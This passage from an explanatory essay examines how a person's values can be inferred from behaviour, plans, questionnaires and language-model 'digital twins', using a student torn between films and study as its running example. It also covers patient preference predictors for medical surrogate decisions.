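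Mara resembles Alice because she keeps planning to study in a room where she can also watch films. If Mara began leaving her laptop at the library, an analyst would have reason to think she was Sophisticated, and some evidence of which choice she wanted her later self to make.

The agents may also have false beliefs. Each gives a probability to every way the world might be and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she may have wanted noodles and not known that it was closed. The analyst therefore treats an explanation θ as a package of beliefs, utilities, type of agent, k and α, and computes

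P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

For Alice's walk, this calculation leaves two main possibilities. Either she acts very erratically, or she is Naive and prefers the café to the doughnut shop, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. In another test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

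Evans and colleagues then compared these inferences with those of human judges. They told 120 people about earlier walks that suggested the agent liked the café, and asked them to rate several explanations of the latest walk. The judges gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the agent's tastes or knowledge, wrote their own explanations. The three most common types were also the three to which the model assigned the highest probability. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency.

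The last experiment is the closest to Mara's case, and its result is the weakest. Of 50 people who saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once, 54% thought it preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, so an even split is within the interval. If each person answered once, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% margin should be nearer 14. The model's 0.59 is the probability that the agent prefers the café, which is hard to compare with the share of people who thought it did. If all 50 people had thought this 59% likely, all 50 would have answered that the agent preferred the café.

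Nobody could check whether the judges or the model were right, because an agent on a grid has no values beyond those a programmer gives it. The experiments still show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, and that a program can give the same kinds of explanation. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

### Fitting Mara's choices and plans at once

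The figures of 5 and 12 fit Mara's evenings if her consistency is 0.55, since 0.55 × (5 − 3) = 1.10, but they fit her plans badly. A week before, studying is ahead by only 12/11 − 5/8 = 0.47, so at the same consistency she would plan to study 56% of the time. The chance that she would plan to study 20 times out of 20 is about 1 in 100,000.

We can repair the fit by changing her values. If a film is worth 14.3, studying is worth 52.6 and her consistency is 1, the model predicts that she watches films on 75% of evenings and plans to study 95% of the time. Alternatively, we can keep the values at 5 for a film and 12 for studying, and assume that she is about twelve times as consistent when she plans as when she chooses. Studying is worth 3.7 times as much as a film in the first case and 2.4 times as much in the second, so how much more she values studying depends on what we assume about noise.

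Robotics researchers have begun to treat different kinds of evidence separately in this way. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person first demonstrates a task freely, then gives more demonstrations after being directed to features that the first ones left unclear. The method assumes the same reward throughout but gives each set of demonstrations its own consistency parameter. The researchers set these parameters using simulated feedback, so the parameters do not measure how much more consistent a real person becomes when paying attention.

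A false belief could also explain Mara's evenings. If she thinks an evening of study has only a one in four chance of helping her, it is worth 12 × ¼ = 3 to her that evening, the same as if she had discounted it. But she would presumably think the same a week earlier, and then she would not plan to study. Her plans are therefore evidence of temptation rather than a false belief, unless she becomes pessimistic about her studies only in the evening. The difference matters in practice because a friend could correct a false belief by showing her last term's marks, which would do little against temptation.

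Once we know someone's bias, it can even make their values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could go for either of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so we learn nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This works only if we know the person is an optimist, since someone who didn't mind falling in the hole might take the same path.

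### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which biases their agents could have. Real people have others, and assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the paper would take, but an analyst who allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

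Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, representing it as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They could adjust the network until it reproduced someone's behaviour, or hold it fixed and adjust the reward. Because an unrestricted planner can fit any behaviour, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. The second is that the person is close to rational, so they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then adapted it to the person's behaviour.

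They tested both methods on 12 simulated walkers in random grid worlds. One was fully rational, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy copies of these. For each method, they planned a route using the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward the route collected. They also measured how often the inferred planner and reward predicted the walker's moves on a new map. The table gives averages over the 12 walkers.

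| Assumption about the walker | Share of possible reward collected | Moves predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 67% | 59% |
| Noisily rational | 80% | 59% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Planner learned, starting close to rational | 86% | 61% |
| Planner learned with no such start | 3% | 69% |

Learning the planner did better than assuming either standard model. The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to find values by fitting behaviour, because without the assumption of near-rationality, the method predicted every walker's moves best but inferred an almost worthless reward.

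The network was also an imperfect planner. For the fully rational walker, replacing it with an exact planning calculation raised the reward collected from about 87% of the possible total with the learned planners to 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from imperfect planning outweighs the gain from learning biases. That is true of most of the walkers without noise, but the exact calculation collected only 9% for some of the noisy ones, and averaged 72% overall. The experiments included no human subjects, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. If we are sure that Mara wants to catch the last bus home, we can learn from her late departures that she underestimates how long things take, but we can't conclude that she makes the same mistake about films.

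Later work studies particular parts of the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) focuses on what people notice when they plan, since someone may walk into an obstacle because they overlooked it, not because they didn't care about it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to infer people's biases treat their policy as fixed, and considers a person who is still learning. If Mara discovered during the 20 evenings that late films ruined her mornings, we should give her later choices more weight than her earlier ones.

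### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why Shah and colleagues needed their assumptions. Suppose an analyst knows Mara's whole policy π, including what she would plan and say, and wants to split it into a reward R and a planner p. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R. For example, nothing Mara does could contradict the claim that she cares only about polishing her shoes and has a defective planner that produces films and study whatever she cares about.

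This is worse than the ambiguities of the previous section. There we assumed that Mara would respond sensibly to new situations, so observing her in them could help to resolve the ambiguities. Now the planner can be anything, so her response to any new situation is another part of the policy, and every reward fits that too.

A helper who is unsure what Mara values may do the wrong thing on her behalf. The regret of a plan under a reward is the highest total possible under that reward minus the total the plan achieves. Suppose a helper books Mara's 20 evenings, knowing only that each will be worth between 0 and 1 to her, and chooses films for n of them and studying for the rest. If films are worth 1 and studying 0, the regret is 20 − n, and if the values are the other way round, it is n. One of these is always at least 10, so whatever the helper books, they can't rule out a regret of half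 the maximum of 20.

The general bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied machines that receive a faulty reward signal, such as a robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum score. They pair every reward function between 0 and 1 with its mirror image, 1 minus that reward, and a fault that makes the signal look the same. Any plan that does well under one reward function must do badly under the other, because its two totals over t steps add up to t. The argument still works if we replace the faulty signal with a person's fallible behaviour, and a reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper therefore thought the transfer had taken little work.

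The bound describes the worst case, in which every reward and every kind of fault remains possible. Everitt and colleagues remark that it is not surprising that nobody can learn from a signal that may have no connection with the truth. We therefore need to ask how much we must assume before we can learn from the signal, and the natural first assumption to try is that the right account is simple.

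### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The shoe-polishing account looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived theories in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this preference for simplicity by measuring an account's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They describe three "degenerate" accounts that are about as short as any account can be, and show how to turn any sensible account into one with the opposite values. The table applies all four accounts to Mara.

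| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She values nothing, and her evenings are mere routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake, and wanted a film on exactly those 15 evenings |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
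| Reverses the sign of the reward, then discounts hyperbolically | −5 for a film, −12 for studying | Studying is the worst thing for her, and she plans to do it because she pursues what is bad for her |

The argument that the first three are among the simplest has two steps. Any account (p, R) that fits Mara also gives us her policy, since we need only apply p to R. Her policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest account of her. Conversely, a few lines of code turn her policy into any of the degenerate accounts. Writing K for complexity and c for the length of a short program,

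K(degenerate account) ≤ K(π) + c, and K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So an account that fits can be at most about 2c shorter than a degenerate one. The sign-flipped account is even easier to get, because we just negate both the reward and the planner, and the two minus signs cancel. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Mara values learning or its opposite.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could express our favourite account in a single character. It also depends on how small c is, and the same reviewer asked for a limit on this constant in an earlier version of the paper. A simplicity prior typically halves an account's probability for each extra bit, so an account that is ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. However, the sign-flipped account is hard to dismiss as too complex,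 because two minus signs take very little code.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if we also count a program's running time. Requiring a simple reward does not exclude the account on which Mara values nothing, and requiring a simple planner does not exclude the one on which she never errs. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate accounts, but it still allows an account that uses one of them for her weekdays and another for her weekends, which can spread the complexity between the reward and the planner.

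This shows only that bad accounts are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also need sensible accounts to be complex to conclude that favouring simple accounts would lead us away from the truth. They argue for this but state it as a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would come close to solving the problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible account contains a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how strong the effect was for each person and each product. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so an account of Mara's mistakes would include information about whoever made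 it. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without success. These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but they are weaker as evidence about the shortest possible program, since a short program can generate a lot of intricate detail.

Much of the conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible account of Mara were as simple as the degenerate ones, a simplicity prior would not distinguish between them, and we would still need some other reason to choose the sensible one. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the wrong accounts.

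Physicists can ignore a similar difficulty. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour relativity over the angels, but physicists don't need to choose between them to make predictions. The choice between accounts of a person's preferences matters because someone may act on them. A comment on the post describes a person who has never tried heroin. One account is that they don't want it, and another is that they do, because they would want more once they had tried it, and are making a mistake by abstaining. Both accounts predict that the person will abstain tomorrow, but a helper who believed the second would buy them heroin.

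### What could supply the missing premise

People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which are premises about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the need for them with Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Shared assumptions explain how Mara's friends can agree that she would rather be studying, but not why they are right. They are also least useful where the analyst most needs them, since Evans and colleagues' judges split almost evenly over the agent who usually chose doughnuts.

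Another reply is to collect different kinds of data. We could ask Mara, but her answer is part of her policy, and it would also fit an account on which she always says the opposite of what she values. We could also look inside her head. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that her internal workings might help us choose between accounts that fit her behaviour equally well, provided we knew what each part of them represented. Observing her in more varied situations would help too. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that, if someone's environments differ enough, the reward inferred from them will carry over to a new environment, even when the analyst can't identify that reward completely. All these data are useful once we assume that Mara's answers are mostly sincere, or that she mostly acts sensibly, but they don't remove the need for such assumptions.

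Manipulation tests this reply. Suppose Mara watches the next film whenever a streaming service plays it automatically. She may want more films in that situation, or her wants may be the same and the service overrides them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their formalism can express both accounts, and that both predict her behaviour perfectly. They define overriding as putting someone in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by their own reward. That definition seems right, but we can apply it only if we already know the reward. It also implies that a helper overrides Mara merely by failing to make her perfectly rational.

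Partial assumptions are the most promising reply, and Shah and colleagues' table shows how much even one can rule out. If we assume that Mara is close to rational, we exclude the accounts on which she always does what is worst for her, but not the account on which she never errs, which fits the assumption perfectly. To exclude that too, we need to limit the possible rewards, for instance by assuming that a film's value can't depend on the date for no reason. Knowing her goal in some tasks also helps. If she plays chess to win and usually finds good moves, then a planner that reverses her values would have to operate only when she is at home, and we can reject it if we assume that she plans in much the same way everywhere.

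Some researchers have hoped to derive the assumptions from the limits of the brain. Many biases might be efficient shortcuts when there is little time to think, at least in the environments where humans evolved. If so, we could work out what people's planners are likely to be and subtract their effects. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. An appetite for sugar may once have helped people survive, but that doesn't mean people who eat cake today do so because they value survival.

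If we assume that Mara is roughly rational, that her values don't change between planning and evening, and that closeness in time is not a reason to care more about something, then the numbers support studying. Few people would dispute the first premise, but many would dispute the third, and economists have debated premises like it for years.

### Deciding which choices to count

Economists who advise governments need to know what makes people better off, and they have usually inferred this from people's choices. Evidence that people choose inconsistently cast doubt on this practice. One response is to set mistaken choices aside and use the rest. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes the aim as recovering the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, free of errors and failures of self-control.

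*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) offers a more cautious method. It uses choices themselves as the guide to welfare, rather than treating them as evidence of an underlying objective. It separates the options in each choice situation from the "ancillary conditions", which may affect what a person chooses but should not affect how we evaluate the options. Examples are the time of the decision, the order in which the options appear, or a random number the person has just seen. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and the method gives no ranking when choices conflict.

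This test ranks neither films nor studying as better for Mara, since she has chosen each when she could have had the other. It would still rank both above staring at the wall, if that was always an option and she never took it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings are never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. But the method doesn't help answer the question we started with.

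An economist can get an answer by excluding some of the choices, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning. If we prune Mara's evening choices and keep her plans, studying is better. If we prune her plans, we still have no answer, because her evening choices conflict with each other. Bernheim and Rangel write that in a reversal like hers, some people would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, and others would trust the later one because we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. They conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Armstrong and Mindermann reached the same conclusion about planners and rewards by a different route.

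We might remove the conflict by redescribing the options, so that "a film chosen on the night" and "a film chosen a week before" are different things. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this would make Mara's choices useless as a guide for anyone choosing for her. If a friend decides for her, the option becomes "a film chosen by a friend", and she has never made a choice about that. They therefore distinguish conditions of experience from conditions of choice. The colour of a car is the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which Mara decides belongs to the ancillary conditions, because there is no such moment when a friend decides for her.

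In applied work, economists often decide which choices to discard by naming a situation in which they trust people to choose well. According to *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025), economists who study sales taxes assume that shoppers choose correctly when the displayed price includes the tax, and treat choices made under other labels as possible mistakes. This assumption is normative but mild, because a shopper who overlooks the tax has a false belief about what she will pay, and we can check that belief against the receipt. The paper also notes that several models of limited rationality produce exactly the choices that some fully rational person would make, so even here the choices may not show whether anyone has made a mistake.

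### Whether there is an error-free chooser to recover

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has stable preferences that don't depend on context, and the shell distorts them before the person acts. If no such agent exists, removing someone's errors might not leave a set of preferences.

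The objection goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find Mara's reward function from her behaviour, even if she has one. Infante and colleagues think she may not have one. Evans and colleagues' method seems open to this criticism, because it gives every agent a fixed utility function and attributes all inconsistency to discounting and beliefs. If Mara's liking for films depends on her mood, on who is in the flat and on what she did the day before, then the 5 is an average over these circumstances rather than a fixed value that temptation hides.

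The criticism largely doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel, since their basic method assumes nothing about what lies behind a choice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later account of the approach, presents this as the approach's main advantage. But the criticism does apply when anyone prunes some choices on the grounds that others show what a person really wants.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and if we use it to define purified preferences, we do seem to need an inner reasoner who gets everything right. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. It lets us say which of Mara's attitudes clash, and what a consistent set would look like, without assuming that some part of her already holds that set.

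This removes the psychological objection but leaves open which attitude Mara should give up. Her attitudes would be consistent if she stopped wanting films on study nights or if she stopped planning to study. Consistency doesn't favour either change, just as a rule against contradiction doesn't determine which of two contradictory beliefs a person should drop. Until she decides, there may be no fact about which evening is better for her.

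The objection from the missing inner agent is weakest against corrections of false beliefs. If Mara skips studying because she thinks Thursday's test is next week, we can tell she has made a mistake just from the date of the test and her wish to pass. Hardly anyone would say we were inventing a purified Mara. Correcting for temptation is different, because at eight o'clock she may know every relevant fact and still want the film. The best reason to call that a mistake is that she would call it one herself. If she looked back on the 15 evenings without regret, the hyperbolic model would fit her choices and plans just as well, but we would have much less reason to call what it corrects a bias.

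## Asking the person: questionnaires, dilemmas and language models

An analyst who wants to know whether Mara regrets her 15 film evenings can ask her. If we assume she is mostly sincere, we can learn things from her answers that we can't learn from how she spends her evenings, such as why she studies and what she would do with options she has never had. The methods below run from the most structured to the least. A fixed questionnaire makes people easy to compare but may omit what matters most to one of them, while an open interview leaves room for that but makes people harder to compare.

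### From rating scales to open interviews

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built his value questionnaires around ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people who care about different things, such as success or having a good time. They rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The 21-item version has three descriptions for universalism and two for each of the other values.

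To score a value, the analyst averages the items that measure it and subtracts the respondent's average over all 21 items. Suppose Mara rates the achievement items 5 and 5 and the hedonism items 5 and 4, and her overall average is 4. She scores +1.0 on achievement and +0.5 on hedonism. Her flatmate also gives achievement two 5s, but his overall average is 5, so he scores 0. Schwartz recommends the subtraction because some people give high ratings to everything, and because a value affects decisions through its importance relative to other values. But if the flatmate does care more than Mara about everything, the subtraction hides that difference.

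One person's profile should be read cautiously when each value has only two items. If Mara had rated one achievement item 4 instead of 5, achievement and hedonism would have tied. Averaging over thousands of respondents reduces the effect of such small differences, so the short version is better for comparing countries than for understanding Mara. A later version has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrower values.

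The profile can help explain why Mara studies. She may want to succeed, which Schwartz classes as achievement, or she may be curious, which he classes as self-direction. We can't work out from the profile what she should do on Tuesday, because no item mentions films or courses, and an analyst has to decide which value each activity serves. Schwartz also arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side. Achievement and hedonism are neighbours, so high scores on both are unsurprising and don't show how to trade one off against the other.

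Discrete choice experiments measure such trade-offs. *Unlocking Patient Preferences* explains that in medicine, patients choose between hypothetical treatments that differ in several features at once. Analysts usually fit some version of the logit model to the answers. Because the researcher sets the features, an experiment can separate things that always go together in life. Mara's evenings could not show whether she enjoys films more or is avoiding the tiredness that follows studying. A choice experiment could offer her an evening of study that leaves her fresh the next day. The drawback is that her choice is hypothetical, so she gives up nothing by making it.

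A choice experiment records what people choose but not their reasons. Researchers can find out the reasons by posing a dilemma between two things a person cares about and asking them to explain their decision. Suppose a friend in distress phones Mara the night before her exam. Mara might go to her friend because exams can be retaken, or because she once promised that she always would. She makes the same choice either way, but only the first reason suggests that she would stay at home if the exam were her last chance. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes software under development in Singapore that uses scenarios in a similar way and is meant to infer how a patient's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, change with context.

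Interviews give people the most freedom in what they say. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It followed a protocol sociologists wrote for another project, which includes the request "Tell me the story of your life", and improvised follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. In such an interview, Mara might mention that she enrolled on her course because her mother had to leave school at 15. No rating scale would have prompted her to say so, though someone still has to judge whether her reason reflects a value or a sense of guilt.

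### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Inferring a person's values is hardest for doctors and families when the person can no longer answer questions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive.

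The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, which means the family should choose what the patient would choose if she could. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, predicted the patient's choice correctly only 68% of the time. The task is also distressing. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a study in which a third of surrogates in intensive care units developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions.

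Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, gender and other characteristics. An algorithm could then estimate what someone like S would want. If most young women with her background would refuse tube feeding, the algorithm would predict that S would too.

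Critics objected that this is the wrong kind of evidence, for two reasons. First, a group average is inaccurate for anyone with unusual values, just as a prior taken from other students would be for Mara if she were exceptionally fond of films. The second objection would apply even to an algorithm that never made a mistake. In its strong form, it holds that a decision made for S should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that S took into account or would have. S would hardly have refused tube feeding because most women of 26 would, so on this view that statistic should not be used to decide for her.

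Earp and colleagues designed their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. They would take a large language model already trained on a vast body of general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small collection of text by or about S. With permission from S or her surrogate, the collection might include her health records, answers to questionnaires and choice experiments, emails, social media posts and purchases. Developers could give the medical material more weight by training on it more times. The family could then ask the model which treatment S would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide for her. It might predict that S would want to continue treatment even though most women like her would not.

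In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) replies with a dilemma. Either S's records contain something that expresses her values on the matter or they don't. If they do, the family should read those records themselves, because fine-tuning discards the context. The model learns the words of a message but not whether S was joking, whom she was writing to or how long ago she wrote it. If they don't, the model still answers in something like S's voice, but it relies on patterns in the general text it was first trained on, so its answer would be another group-based prediction that looks personal. Marchegiani gives the example of a model that infers a refusal of life support from Chinese takeaways and horror films.

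Marchegiani prefers a system that searches the patient's records and shows the family relevant passages word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret the passages.

However, the dilemma leaves out evidence that bears on a question without answering it. S may never have mentioned tube feeding but may have written hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and religion. Marchegiani would count many of these as relevant and show them to the family, who must then work out what they imply for the decision. Surrogates get this wrong about a third of the time. A model might do better, which experiments could test. The complaint about false reassurance is harder to answer. A P4 is supposed to report how certain S would have been, but the family also needs to know how much evidence the model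 has. Showing them the passages alongside the prediction would help.

### Checking predictions against the person

If someone can still answer questions, we can test a predictor by hiding some of their answers from it. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tries to predict the 2023 answers of 6,276 members of LISS, a Dutch survey panel, from their earlier answers alone. The percentage of correct predictions means little until we compare it with the score of a rule that ignores everything about the individual, such as predicting the most common answer for everyone, and with how often people repeat their own answers when asked again.

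Park and colleagues measured both. They gave a language model different kinds of information about each participant and instructed it to answer as that person would. The questions came from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality inventory, and five economic games played for real money. Participants answered everything again two weeks later. The study dates from 2024, but the figures below come from its revised version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

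| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 59.3% | none | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Predicting survey answers from demographics is almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, which is right 59.3% of the time. Using the interview and other survey answers together raises accuracy to 72.8%, two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the retest figure of 79.5%. A shorter interview would have done nearly as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

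Researchers often divide accuracy by retest consistency instead, which gives 72.8/79.5 = 92%, but giving everyone the same answer scores 75% on the same measure. This practice has caused confusion in the debate about patient preference prediction. Marchegiani writes that Park's simulations were correct 84% of the time, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) puts their accuracy at about 85%. Both figures are ratios of this kind. The interview-based simulations matched nearer 70% of people's answers.

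Retest consistency is a useful benchmark for a predictor's accuracy, but a predictor can exceed it. Suppose Mara has a settled view on a set of yes/no questions, and each of her answers independently matches that view with probability p. Two of her answers to the same question then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 79.5% of the time, p is about 0.88. A predictor that knew her settled view would therefore match about 88% of her answers, more than the 79.5% that her own earlier answers match. However, if she remembers what she said two weeks ago and repeats it, her consistency will make her views look more settled than they are.

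In the games, a two-hour interview and a long survey did not help the model predict how people would divide money or whether they would cooperate, which is a reason for caution about inferring values from what people say. The model's predictions were in fact slightly less correlated with participants' choices when it had the interview or survey (0.45 to 0.50) than when it had only demographics or a short self-description (about 0.56). Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves without showing how this translates into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Mara might likewise talk at length about her love of learning in an interview that does little to predict how she spends her evenings.

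### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Other researchers have built "digital twins", models of particular people, from the public dataset Twin-2K-500. It holds the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins were 71.7% accurate on questions held back from them. That is about 88% of the accuracy people reach in matching their own earlier answers when asked the same questions again.

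The most demanding test so far gave less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by closeness, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale would score 0.83. Giving the language model a person's 500 answers made almost no difference to its accuracy. The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for the same model with demographics alone, 0.734 with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

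They did help the model tell people apart. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second correctly identifies who feels less in control. That would help a researcher sort people into groups. Someone choosing for Mara would gain less, because they need to know whether she would rather study tonight, not whether she is keener on studying than her flatmate.

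The twins also resembled one another too much, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. They also tended to be too well informed and too rational. For instance, they did not show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) similarly reports that a few facts from a person's profile predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the real person's. A twin of Mara might therefore answer as a typical student would and miss what is unusual about her.

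Park and colleagues found the opposite on one of these points. Their best simulations matched the person on 73% of survey answers, while the generic model matched on only 64%. Park's newer language model may explain part of the difference, though Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the correlation above 0.23. The kind of question probably matters more. Park's participants had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews and had given some basis for inferring it for another four in ten, whereas Peng's studies often asked about topics the original 500 questions hadn't covered. This would also explain why the interviews did not help with the economic games. If so, a P4 may struggle to predict treatment preferences, because few people's emails contain much about treatments such as tube feeding.

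Using personal data also puts privacy at risk. In 2026 the Pew Research Center built twins of its survey panellists from their demographic profiles and earlier answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined a sample of this kind and found that demographic details added little to predictions about individuals. Eight earlier answers uniquely identified 18% of respondents.

### What the medical tests have measured

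Nobody can check a prediction about S by asking S. Earp and colleagues add in their 2026 reply that illness may change even a patient who recovers, so her view afterwards may differ from the one she held before. They suggest testing predictors on healthy people who answer hypothetical questions, and on patients close to losing capacity, whose wishes researchers can record beforehand. They had not finished or formally tested a full P4 when they wrote, but they cite a similar prototype by other researchers that reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is slightly higher than the 68% that Shalowitz and colleagues found for surrogates, though the two figures come from different questions and patients. A fair comparison would have surrogates and the software predict the same people's answers.

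NUS Medicine reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early version of its software. Its project page doesn't give the number of participants or a baseline. The software is also meant to help people think through their choices, and if participants saw its suggestion before they decided, the suggestion may have caused some of the agreement.

Choice experiments offer a more controlled test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated answers for 50 synthetic patients from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from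 53% with five example choices, barely better than guessing, to 64% with ten, and then levelled off.

Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogate decision-makers. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), says that GPT-4 surpassed caregivers and puts their accuracy at 50%. The model's lead over human surrogates could therefore be about 20 points or about 2, depending on which figure we use for the surrogates' accuracy.

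A larger problem is that a synthetic patient has no values. Statistical rules generate her choices, so predicting them shows that a model has recovered the rules, but not that it would work on a real person, who may be tired or confused, or may care about something the experiment left out. Accuracy on synthetic patients also has an upper limit, which depends on how much randomness the rules include. If we generated a synthetic Mara who watches a film with probability 0.75, always predicting a film would be right 75% of the time, and no method could do better. Unless we know that limit for the cancer data, we can't tell whether 70.5% is poor or close to the best possible.

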